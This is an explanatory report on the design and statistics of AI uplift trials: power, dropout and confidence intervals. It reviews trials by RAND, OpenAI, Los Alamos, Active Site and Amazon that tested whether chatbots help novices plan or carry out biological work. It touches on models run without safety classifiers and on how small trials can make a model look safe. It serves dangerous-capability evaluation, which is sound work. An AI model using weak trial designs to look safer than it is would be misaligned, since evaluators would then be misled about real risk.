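# Session length, dropout and statistical power in long trials of AI assistance

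## How uplift trials work and why their length matters

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to AI changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, give one group an AI system and withhold it from another, set both the same work and count who succeeds. Researchers have used the method in education, medicine, law and software engineering. AI safety evaluators use it to find out whether AI would let people carry out a dangerous task they could not otherwise manage. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running such trials, notes that the name is slightly misleading because some trials find no improvement.

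A trial like this is fairly easy to run when the work fits into an afternoon, but much of the work that worries safety evaluators takes days or weeks. Longer trials cost more per participant and have more dropouts, so they can end with too few people to tell a real effect from chance.

### Why benchmark scores do not settle the question

Evaluators already have a cheaper tool than uplift trials: the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers put directly to an AI model and score, and can rerun on every new model. Benchmarks used to offer some reassurance about dangerous knowledge, because a model that did worse than experts on questions about laboratory work was unlikely to turn a beginner into an expert. They no longer offer that reassurance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models scored mostly below human experts on public multiple-choice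 tests of biological risk in early 2023 and then rapidly overtook them. According to a post from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

A model's high score on a written test doesn't show what a person can do with its help. The person has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers, and carry out the instructions by hand. Some people would also have succeeded with a search engine, and an AI that only replaces the search engine adds little. A trial accounts for both by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Active Site, a research organisation, ran an eight-week laboratory trial of this kind. Its paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found that AI had no significant effect on novices' success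 at the core tasks, although the models had scored well on written tests.

A drawback of this realism is that a trial measures the model's capability and the participants' skill in using it together. METR warns that a trial may therefore underestimate what the same model could do for experienced users. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

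### Arms, random assignment and the endpoint

Each group in a trial is called an arm. Participants in the control arm work without AI, often with ordinary internet access, while those in the AI arm work with AI. A trial may also have an agent-assisted arm, whose participants direct an AI that carries out steps itself instead of only answering questions.

Researchers assign participants to the arms at random. If participants chose for themselves, the keener and more skilful might choose the AI, and the measured effect of the AI would partly reflect their skill. Random assignment balances the arms, on average, in everything that affects the result, including things that nobody thought to measure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the standard reporting guideline for medical trials, gives a second benefit, which is that researchers can work out how large a difference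 chance alone would produce, because chance alone formed the groups. With a few dozen people per arm, the arms can still be poorly balanced, so for trials of fewer than about 200 people the guideline suggests restricting the randomisation, for instance by randomising separately within each level of experience.

The endpoint is the outcome a trial measures, and the primary endpoint is the one researchers name in advance as decisive. The 33 recommendations in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) include choosing a single primary outcome before the experiment begins, because researchers with many outcomes to pick from are strongly tempted to report selectively. In the trials this report covers, the endpoint is often whether or not a participant finished the task. The base rate is the share of the control arm that finishes.

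### Three measures of length

"An eight-week trial" is an ambiguous description because it doesn't say how many hours people work. Suppose a participant works four hours at a time, three days a week, for five weeks. The session length, or time worked at one sitting, is four hours. The participant-hours total 60, or 6,000 for a hundred people on the same schedule. The calendar duration is five weeks. Someone who works one hour a week for eight weeks is in a longer trial by the calendar but works less than a seventh as many hours.

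Session length limits how much of a task a person can do without having to stop and resume later. Participant-hours account for much of a trial's cost and also affect how likely participants are to finish. Providers can change a model partway through a trial, sometimes without announcing it, and Paskov and colleagues note that this risk grows with the trial's calendar duration. If the change reaches all users at the same time, the comparison between groups may still be valid, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing product instead of one fixed model. A trial that runs for more weeks also gives control participants more chances to use a chatbot at home. Its results can also come too late to inform the model's release, since METR puts the usual gap between the end of a model's training and its planned release at days or a few weeks.

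### Significance, power and the confidence interval

If 10 of 50 people succeed in the control arm and 15 of 50 in the AI arm, the success rates are 20% and 30%. The risk ratio is the AI arm's rate divided by the control arm's, which here is 1.5. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often a bad one. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference.

Luck could easily have produced those five extra successes. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, is about 0.25. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower, so this one is not. The p-value is not the probability that AI has no effect. Gan (2025) stresses this distinction in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*.

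A 95% confidence interval is more useful. It gives a range of effects that fit the data, and if the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. In the example it runs from about 0.75 to 3.0, so AI may have cut the success rate by a quarter, tripled it, or had any effect in between. When the interval includes 1, which means no effect, the result is not significant.

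Statistical power is the probability that a trial finds a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Designers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a difference of that size. Power depends on the size of the difference, so a trial that is very likely to detect a fivefold rise may still be very likely to miss a doubling.

### How many people a trial needs

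Designers work backwards from the power they want. For a yes-or-no endpoint, Gan gives the standard formula:

n per arm = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the success rates that the designers expect in the two arms. The bottom of the fraction is the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed, with everything else fixed. The square brackets hold the noise, measured as variance. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at a success rate of 50% and shrinks towards zero at either extreme. The term z_alpha sets how strict the test is. At the usual 5% level, counting differences in either direction, it equals 1.96, so the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the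 trial would detect it only half the time. The term z_beta adds a margin to raise that chance, and for 80% power it equals 0.84. The two terms add up to 2.80, which gives 7.84 when squared.

Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 40% succeed with it. The noise is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 and the squared gap is 0.04, so the fraction is 10 and the trial needs 79 people per arm. If the task is harder, and 5% succeed without AI and 10% with it, the noise falls to 0.1375 and the squared gap to 0.0025. The fraction is then 55, and the trial needs 432 people per arm. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* uses a slightly different version of the formula for the same two rates and gets 433.

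AI doubles success in both cases, but the harder task needs five and a half times as many people because the noise falls to about a third while the squared gap falls to a sixteenth. For any doubling from a base rate p, the noise divided by the squared gap simplifies to 3/p − 5, which makes it easy to try other base rates.

| Success rate without AI → with AI | People needed per arm | Expected successes in the control arm |
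|---|---|---|
| 20% → 40% | 79 | 16 |
| 10% → 20% | 196 | 20 |
| 5% → 10% | 432 | 22 |
| 1% → 2% | 2,313 | 23 |

The last column barely changes because a trial needs about twenty successes in its control arm to detect a doubling. When success is rare, the only way to get that many is to recruit many participants.

Few uplift trials are large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Split into two equal arms, 110 people give about 65% power to detect the rise from 20% to 40%, and about 17% for the rise from 5% to 10%. (The second figure is rough because the formula uses an approximation that Gan recommends only when each arm can expect at least five successes and five failures.) *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for novel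 claims about AI, which would raise the two sample sizes in the example by about 70%.

### What extra hours do to power

Give people two hours for a task that takes twenty, and nobody in either arm finishes. Both success rates sit at zero, and no number of participants will reveal a difference. Statisticians call this a floor effect. More hours lift the rates off the floor and, if the AI helps, open a gap between them. (With unlimited time the gap may close again, because everyone finishes.)

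The hours cost money, though, and a fixed budget covers fewer people when each one works longer. Suppose a team can pay for 4,000 participant-hours, enough for 400 people to work ten hours each or 100 people to work forty. Suppose also that the success rates in the two arms are 5% and 10% at ten hours, and 20% and 40% at forty. The short trial, with 200 people per arm, has about 48% power. The long trial has about 61%, even with only 50 people per arm. But if 30% of each arm drops out of the long trial and isn't replaced, its power falls to about 46%, slightly below the short trial's.

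Under other assumptions, a different option would be best. A team has to choose before it knows the base rate at forty hours, which may never have been measured. Gan notes that even modestly overestimating the effect when planning a study can leave it underpowered.

Long tasks also tend to be chains, in which a participant must complete every step to count as a success. If a task has five independent steps and a beginner has a 50% chance at each, only about 3% of beginners finish. Requiring every step need not reduce power much if AI helps with all of them. Raising the chance at each step from 50% to 60% raises the share who finish from 3% to nearly 8%. Detecting that increase takes about 370 people per arm, close to the 385 needed to detect the improvement at a single step. But if AI helps with only one step, the share who finish rises from 3.1% to just 3.75%, and a trial that measures only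 completion would need more than 13,000 people per arm to detect an improvement that is much easier to see at the step itself.

### When participants leave

Attrition is the loss of participants, or of their data, after random assignment. If people drop out because they catch flu or move house, and do so at the same rate in both arms, the remaining groups are still comparable and the trial only loses power. Designers can plan for this by dividing the required number of participants by the share they expect to keep. In the example, which needs 79 people per arm, they would recruit 88 per arm if they expected a 10% loss and 113 if they expected a 30% loss.

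Differential attrition, where the amount or kind of loss differs between arms, can make an AI that has no effect appear to help or harm. Suppose each arm has 100 people and the AI is useless, so 20 people in each arm would succeed if everyone stayed. If 30 control participants who would have failed get discouraged and quit, 20 of the remaining 70 succeed. That is 29%, compared with 20% in the AI arm, so the AI looks harmful. If instead the control arm loses ten of its most capable participants, who resent working without a tool they use every day, ten of the remaining 90 succeed. That is 11%, so the useless AI seems to have nearly doubled the success rate. Even if both arms lose the same number of people, the result is biased when weak participants leave one arm and strong ones leave the other. This is why *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* treats a difference in the causes of dropout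 as seriously as a difference in its frequency.

Uplift trials are more vulnerable to dropout than drug trials. There is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, so participants know which arm they are in, and those disappointed with their assignment have more time to quit in a longer trial.

An intention-to-treat analysis compares all participants in the groups they were assigned to, including those who dropped out and those in the AI arm who never opened the AI. A per-protocol analysis compares only those who completed the trial as planned. This loses the balance that random assignment created, because completers have selected themselves, though it does avoid judging an AI by people who ignored it. Intention-to-treat is the preferred main analysis in both CONSORT and the 2026 guidelines for AI trials.

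That choice dilutes the measured effect when people don't use the AI they were assigned. If a quarter of the AI arm ignores the AI, a rise from 20% to 40% among users shrinks to a rise from 20% to 35% across the arm, and the trial needs about 135 people per arm instead of 79. The researchers must also decide what to record for people who dropped out. The simplest choice is to count them as failures. In the invented case where the strugglers quit, this gives the correct result of 20 successes out of 100 in each arm. In the case where the capable quit, it gives 10 against 20, a false doubling. The right rule depends on why people left, which researchers can't determine from the outcome data alone.

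### "No effect found" and "this effect ruled out"

A non-significant result can mean either that AI made no difference or that it made one and the trial missed it. The p-value can't show which, because conventional p-value analysis can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, not for it (Halsey, 2025, *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*).

A confidence interval shows which effect sizes a trial can rule out. Suppose that 4 of 79 people succeed in each arm of a small trial, and 22 of 432 in each arm of a large one. Both trials observe a success rate of 5% and a risk ratio of 1, so either could fairly be reported as finding no effect. But the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.26 to 3.9 in the small trial, and from about 0.56 to 1.8 in the large one. The small trial therefore can't rule out a tripling of the success rate, while the large trial rules out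 even a doubling at that level of confidence.

Even the large trial has not shown that AI has no effect, since its data are easily compatible with a rise of one half. Whether that is reassuring depends on how large an effect would matter, and someone has to decide that beforehand. Similarly, in surgery, *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery* observes that a non-significant estimate with a narrow enough confidence interval may exclude any benefit large enough to justify a costlier operation. Halsey recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers name the smallest effect they would care about and test whether the data exclude anything bigger.

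Small trials can also overstate an effect. With 79 people per arm and four successes among the controls, the AI arm needs at least 12 successes for the difference to be significant. If AI actually doubles the success rate, the estimated effect in a trial that reaches significance this way will be at least a tripling.

An underpowered null is a non-significant result from a trial that would probably have missed an effect large enough to matter. Power should be calculated for that effect, whose size the researchers should have fixed in advance. Some researchers instead use the effect their trial happened to observe, a practice both Gan and CONSORT reject. Power calculated that way merely restates the p-value and is usually low when the result is not significant, so it would make almost any null look underpowered.

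## Two small trials: RAND's seven-week team exercise and the three-day Los Alamos pilot

RAND, a US policy research organisation, ran one of the earliest uplift trials in 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether the chatbots of summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack better than the internet alone did. Those chatbots are long out of date, but the exercise still shows how a long trial can take thousands of hours and produce very little data.

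### Forty-five people, twelve scores

The 45 participants had seven calendar weeks and could each work up to 80 hours. They worked in 15 teams of three, with 27 people from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Each team played a group of attackers in one of four invented scenarios and wrote a plan, which nobody carried out.

The main comparison used 12 of the teams. Each scenario had one team with only the internet, one with the internet and a chatbot that RAND calls LLM A, and one with the internet and another chatbot, LLM B. RAND added three teams, all with AI, to test people with different backgrounds. Two had little experience of biology or chatbots, and members of the third knew chatbots very well.

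Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility separately, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They argued over the scores at a two-day meeting and then submitted final ones. RAND combined each plan's two scores into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This gives uneven plans a lower score, so a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3.0.

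Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it 3.52, so the AI teams did slightly worse, by 0.22 points (p = 0.64). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a later review of the field, summarises the exercise as 15 teams and p = 0.64. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Both figures are correct, but the p-value comes from only 12 teams, eight with AI and four without it.

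It would be more misleading still to count people. Thirty-six people worked in those 12 teams, but RAND assigned whole teams to arms, and each team wrote one plan and got one score. Teammates also share a scenario, a division of labour and whatever idea took hold in the first week, so their results are not three separate pieces of evidence about AI. The standard formula for how much evidence grouped people provide is:

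effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

N is the number of people, m is the size of each team, and r is the correlation between teammates' results. If teammates were no more alike than strangers, r would be 0 and all 36 people would count separately. With one shared score per team, r is 1 and the 36 people count as 12. If RAND had scored every member separately and found a correlation of 0.5, the 36 people would have counted as 18. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of random assignment according to who can influence whom.

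### What RAND's result can exclude

RAND published every team's score, so it is easy to work out a confidence interval. The 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about −1.25 to +0.80 points. (Copying out each team's score three times, once per member, would halve the width of that interval without adding any information.)

Even a rise of 0.80 would have taken the average plan only from 3.5 to 4.3, still well below 7, where RAND's scale becomes "satisfactory". So it's fair to conclude that the two chatbots together did not bring the average plan anywhere near workable. For LLM A alone, the comparison is four teams against four, and the interval runs from about −1.8 to +2.0.

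Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. An observed gap of roughly that size would only just have reached significance, so the power to detect a true gap of 1.0 was only about 50%. For 80% power, the true gap would have had to be about 1.4 points. The researchers also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times the sample, or 120 teams and 360 people. Even this looks optimistic, because the required sample grows with the square of the ratio between the two differences. That ratio is about 4.5, so the sample should be nearer twenty times as large.

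Most of the noise came from differences between teams. In the third scenario, three teams used LLM B. The regular team scored 3.24, the inexperienced team 1.25 and the chatbot specialists 5.24, the highest of all 15 scores. The specialists finished late, and only four experts scored their plan. Those experts did not hold the meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by their chat logs, the specialists seem to have owed their score more to careful reading of published papers than to the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had AI.

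The seven-week duration may have added to this noise, since participants had other deadlines and commitments. Mouton and colleagues suggest that future exercises require less time from each participant, for instance by giving every team the same background information or a starting concept.

The chatbots' safeguards also make the result harder to interpret. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users often gave up and went back to searching the web. The exercise therefore measured how much a chatbot with safeguards helps, which may be less than the underlying model could help without them.

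Mouton and colleagues nevertheless state flatly that attack planning was beyond the capabilities of 2023's chatbots, although they concede that their results could not disprove a risk. RAND's press release went further, saying that such models do not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said this may be an overstatement because the exercise covered only planning. The confidence interval is a second reason for caution, at least about smaller effects.

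### OpenAI's alternative: more people, shorter sessions

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which OpenAI published in January 2024, the same month as RAND's final report, describes a very different trial. Its 100 participants, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, worked alone. Within each group, 25 had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five written research questions in a single supervised session of up to five hours. The median participant needed a little over three hours, and only two people ran out of time.

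RAND's main comparison used up to 2,880 participant-hours and produced 12 independent results, while OpenAI's used perhaps 300 and produced 100. A trial with 25 people per arm has 80% power to detect a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. RAND compared four teams with eight, so it needed a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations for the same power.

In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI measured several outcomes on several tasks, which made a false positive more likely. It therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, and none of the differences were significant. But OpenAI notes that the accuracy difference would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome it tested. Whether the trial counts as a null result therefore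 depends on the choice of endpoint.

OpenAI lists cost and time among its reasons for stopping at 100 participants. It also deliberately kept the number low because each extra participant would be one more person who had studied how to create a biological threat, a concern most trials don't have.

The sessions could be short because each task took only 20 to 30 minutes. The tasks tested whether people could find and write down information. Physically making something can't be tested in an afternoon, and OpenAI acknowledges that it might be a much bigger obstacle.

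### Ten novices at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, did test physical work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and gave them a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

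Each day's work depended on the previous day's. On the first attempt, the results were:

- Day one: four of five controls passed, and all five participants with AI.
- Day two: one of the four remaining controls passed, and three of the five with AI.
- Day three: everyone still in the running passed, which meant one control and three participants with AI.

One of five controls finished at the first attempt, compared with three of five in the AI arm. Those who failed could try again, and one more person in the AI arm succeeded, for a total of four. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one additional control succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two of five, but they then give the control total as three of five. Their table of individual participants shows that two controls succeeded the second time, so three is correct.

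A final chemical check, the test of success according to the methods section, found the intended product for only two controls and three participants with AI. The difference between the arms is therefore one person by this check and two by the other result.

The help participants received also makes the two arms harder to compare. An expert assisted anyone who got stuck and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. The controls therefore had expert help as well as the internet, and more of them needed the second attempt (four, against two in the AI arm). The help probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the controls' success rate as what people could do unaided.

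The three-day Los Alamos pilot also took much longer to arrange than to run. Los Alamos had been assessing GPT-4o as a laboratory aid since July 2024 (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*), and the pilot's results appeared in December 2025. During that time the researchers dropped an earlier version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, because volunteers found it distracting and repeatedly got instructions to press red buttons that their equipment didn't have.

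### Fisher's exact test with five people per arm

Three successes against one appears to favor AI, but the usual formulas for a p-value are unreliable with so few people. Fisher's exact test avoids those formulas by counting every way the random assignment could have turned out.

If AI made no difference, the four people who finished at the first attempt would have done so in either arm, and only luck put three of them in the AI arm. There are 252 ways to split ten people into two arms of five. In 60 of these, exactly three of the four finishers land in the AI arm, and in 6 more all four do. The one-sided p-value, which counts only outcomes at least as favourable to AI as the real one, is therefore 66/252, or 0.26. Counting outcomes at least as lopsided in either direction doubles it to 0.52.

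| What counts as success | Without AI | With AI | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Final check found the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

A gap of three successes wouldn't have been enough either. Three successes against none gives a one-sided p-value of 0.08, as does five against two, and four against one gives 0.10. The p-value falls below 0.05 only with a gap of four or more. Four against none, or five against one, gives 0.024 (0.048 two-sided). A significant result therefore required nearly everyone in the AI arm to succeed and nearly everyone in the control arm to fail.

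Even if AI raised the success rate from 20% to 80%, only about 38% of trials with five people per arm would show a gap of four or more. Detecting a rise from 20% to 60% with 80% power would take 20 to 30 people per arm. A trial that size would be manageable by medical standards, but it is four to six times the size of this one, and an expert has to watch each participant for days.

The 95% confidence interval for the first-attempt result is also too wide to show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate. It runs from a decrease of about 16 percentage points to an increase of about 73.

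### The case for description over power

Romero-Severson and colleagues knew that their pilot was too small for a significant result. They also argue, under the heading "Description over power", that uplift studies in general should not aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests.

They have three main reasons. First, they doubt that a formal test would work, because people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is so hard to measure. Second, they think that knowing how AI changes what people do is more useful than a yes-or-no answer, since it can suggest safeguards. For example, if novices depend on AI to operate unfamiliar equipment, a developer could have the model refuse to give that kind of instruction. Third, they wrote that regulators and designers did not yet use uplift studies for go/no-go decisions, so nobody needed a single unambiguous answer.

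The second reason is the strongest, and the pilot supports it. The pilot uncovered the nonexistent red buttons and found that o1's long answers slowed people down. Researchers couldn't have learned either from a p-value, and both are useful to know before running a large trial.

The argument from variability is much weaker, because human variability is the reason researchers randomise and recruit many participants. If people differ enormously, five of them are a poor guide to how AI affects the rest, whether the evidence is a success rate or an observer's notes. A mistake that one user in ten makes has a 59% chance of not appearing among five users. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that a larger study is more likely to capture important behaviour.

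They propose that the AI arm have about as many people as the inverse of the chance that a would-be attacker gives up after a failure. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up each time, that means at least 100 people. The reasoning seems to be that such a person would try about 100 times on average, so even a success that AI makes possible once in 100 attempts matters. But 100 people have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success, and a 95% chance takes about 300. A single success in the AI arm also can't show that AI was the cause, because a lucky novice without AI might have managed the same thing. Testing that requires a control arm and enough successes to compare, so statistical power is still a concern.

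### Tasks that most controls cannot finish

Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend tasks with high "resolution", meaning that few or no controls can complete them. If most controls succeed anyway, AI can't raise the success rate much. Their own task was too easy by this standard. They expect finding an ideal task to be very expensive, so they suggest making an ordinary one harder, for example with a time limit, missing supplies or mislabelled samples.

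Whether a near-impossible task improves a trial's statistical power depends on how AI changes the success rate. If AI adds 20 percentage points whatever the starting rate, the hard task is better, because a trial needs about 40 people per arm to detect a rise from 0% to 20% but more than 100 to detect a rise from 40% to 60%. If AI instead multiplies the success rate by five, the hard task is worse. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 280 people per arm, while a rise from 10% to 50% takes about 17. A task that the control arm can't finish is therefore useful only if a good share of the AI arm can.

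A time limit, which a patient attacker wouldn't face, may stop the AI arm as well as the controls. It also makes the trial test how fast people can work rather than what they can do.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend segmented tasks, so that researchers still learn something from people who fail early. The researchers split the work into stages, and everyone attempts every stage, whether or not they passed the one before. In practice, this means giving someone who failed on day one a working sample for day two.

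The Los Alamos pilot didn't use a segmented task, which would have made its day-three results more useful. On the first attempt, only one person in the control arm reached day three, compared with three in the AI arm. All four passed, but this is almost no evidence about whether AI helps with day three. The comparison is also unfair, because random assignment balanced the original groups of five, not the people who remained after two days of failures. With a segmented task, all ten would have attempted day three, and the arms would still have been comparable.

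Segmenting a trial adds tests, which raises the chance of a false positive unless the researchers pick one main outcome beforehand. It also removes a real part of the difficulty. In an actual project, a small mistake on Monday can ruin Wednesday's work, but a participant who receives a fresh sample each morning never faces that problem. Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the chance of finishing the whole task only if the stages are independent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for AI safety tests, describes a similar trade-off between studying a whole process and studying single steps closely. Researchers can record both, as Active Site did when it tracked progress step by step alongside completion. This is harder in a segmented design, since rescuing people who fail changes what "completion" means. Researchers could count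 a participant as finishing only if they never needed rescuing.

### When someone has to decide

In 2026 Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, reported a trial with 527 participants meant to help decide whether a model was safe to deploy, so the claim that nobody uses uplift studies for go/no-go decisions is out of date. Participants without expert knowledge wrote attack plans with or without AI, and experts scored the plans without knowing which had been written with AI. The researchers counted an effect as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and equal to at least 10% of the scale's range. It also had to appear both when people used AI to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve an existing one. Only the effect on radiological plans met this standard. The developers then added safeguards, and when the model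 was retested it no longer produced material uplift.

Settling that question required an estimate with a known margin of error, to show whether the effect was above or below the threshold. A narrative account of how people used the model could not have provided one.

Requiring significance has a serious flaw, however, when the purpose is to catch danger: a small trial passes almost automatically. Take RAND's exercise. Ten per cent of the range of its nine-point scale is 0.8 points. If AI had truly raised scores by that much, a trial with RAND's 12 teams and the same spread of scores would have reached significance only about a third of the time. In the other two-thirds, a rule like Amazon's would have recorded no material uplift. A developer could therefore make a model look safer simply by recruiting fewer people. (Amazon's own trial was much larger, with about 45 people per group in most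 domains, so this is a problem with the rule more than with how Amazon applied it.)

OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that most statistical methods guard against false positives, but in a test for dangerous capabilities a false negative may do far more harm. That would favour a looser significance threshold than 0.05, not the stricter 0.005 of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. A strict threshold makes sense for claiming that AI has an effect, but not for clearing a model, because the stricter the threshold, the easier it is for the model to pass. With five people per arm, no result could reach 0.005 on a two-sided test, not even five successes against none.

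Halsey asks whether the data exclude the smallest effect that would matter. This is a better rule for clearing a model, because a small trial then provides no reassurance. It also fits what others have asked developers to publish. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls for confidence intervals in the reports that accompany new models, and McCaslin and colleagues want uplift studies to state clearly what they did and did not have the power to show.

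If the line were 10% of the scale, RAND's result would be borderline, since its interval ends at almost exactly 0.8 points. The Los Alamos interval ends at 73 percentage points, so the pilot couldn't be used to clear any model, and Romero-Severson and colleagues don't suggest using it that way. They propose running one or more large laboratory trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find the exact points where AI helps, then turning those into automated tests that developers can repeat on each new model.

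## Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial: attendance and dropout

The Los Alamos researchers proposed a large laboratory trial, but by the time their pilot's results appeared, Active Site had already run one. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five biology tasks. The trial had about fifteen times as many participants as the Los Alamos pilot, and they worked on 39 days instead of three.

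Sessions ran four hours a day, five days a week, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. A participant who attended all 39 sessions worked 156 hours. If the whole group had done so, the total would have been almost 24,000 participant-hours, about eight times the maximum for RAND's main comparison.

The tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production (with a harmless virus) and RNA quantification. The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Participants worked alone, with the necessary equipment but minimal instructions.

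An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Both arms could use the internet, and the AI arm could also use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These models ran without the safety classifiers that block some biology answers, which removed one likely source of the refusals that complicated RAND's result.

Participants knew which arm they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two coordinators who had no part in the judging collected the samples and mixed those from the two arms together. The other staff knew participants only by pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf".

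### Recruiting people who would stay

The researchers advertised at Boston-area universities, on social media, on recruitment sites and at community events. Applicants had to be free for the whole trial, and the researchers turned away anyone who refused random assignment. Losing someone who won't work without AI does less harm at this stage than after assignment, when their departure can unbalance the trial's arms.

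Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models before random assignment, so both arms started with the same preparation.

Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the trial. The recruitment platform Mercor posted one advert under a misleading title, *Chemistry Specialist* (2025), offering $333.33 a week plus a $1,000 completion bonus. The start date was then 2 June, so the total came to $5,000 for twelve weeks, a fifth of which depended on staying to the end. People who withdrew kept their pay for the hours they had worked.

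Mercor also asked for a grade average above 3.5 out of 4. Selecting conscientious students probably helped attendance, but it made the participants less typical of novices in general. The advert promised supervised work with step-by-step protocols, so some people may have found the trial harder than they expected, though it is not known whether anyone left for that reason.

Active Site's *Summer Humanities Fellow* (2026), an advert for a similar eight-week project, offered $26.25 an hour, up from a basic rate of about $16.67 in the previous year's advert. The bonus ranged from $230 to $2,400. Participants could make up days lost to illness but could not take more than three days of holiday. They had to attend an interview and a welcome session before receiving an offer.

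### Who attended

On average, participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions. To count as having completed the trial, a participant had to attend 35 sessions or succeed early at all five tasks. Of the 153 participants, 128 met this standard and 25 (16%) did not. A session counted only if the participant stayed for at least three hours and 36 minutes.

Some participants who did not complete the trial still stayed for much of it. The 128 completers attended 38.9 sessions on average, missing about one session for every ten people. For the overall average to be 37, the other 25 must have attended about 27 sessions on average, or more than 100 hours in the laboratory. Because the reported averages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 24 to 31 sessions. Attendance varied widely within this group, and two people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without ever using the AI.

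Each arm had 64 completers. The non-completers were 12 of the 76 people originally in the control arm (15.8%) and 13 of the 77 in the AI arm (16.9%).

Dropout was nearly equal across the arms, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each arm.

The completers in the two arms were similar in age, previous biology experience and attitudes to AI. More completers in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification (10 of 64, against 3 of 64), but this imbalance existed at the start (12 of 77, against 3 of 76) and wasn't caused by dropout.

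The lack of early data on reasoning ability is a bigger gap in the evidence. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a non-verbal reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. But only 127 participants took the test, and they took it at the end of the trial. Testing everyone in the first week would have shown whether dropouts from one arm had scored higher than dropouts from the other.

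### Why 16% dropout can require 40% more people

The main analysis was intention-to-treat, so it counted all 153 people in the arms they were assigned to. People who dropped out kept their earlier successes and were counted as failing every other task.

Counting dropouts as failures makes sense for measuring how many people finish within eight weeks, but less sense for measuring what a determined person could do, since a student who leaves for a job has not necessarily reached the limit of their ability. The rule especially penalized people who left early. RNA quantification only became available at session 23, so anyone who left before then was counted as failing it without having had the chance to try.

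Counting dropouts as failures also shrinks the measured effect of AI. If the 25 non-completers could not have succeeded in either arm, a 10-point gap among completers would become a gap of about 8.4 points across everyone, because completers made up 84% of the total. All nine people who finished the three core tasks were among the 128 completers, so none of the 25 did.

The researchers calculated that they needed 150 people and aimed to enrol 160, which allowed for a loss of about 6%. They enrolled 153, and 16% of them fell short.

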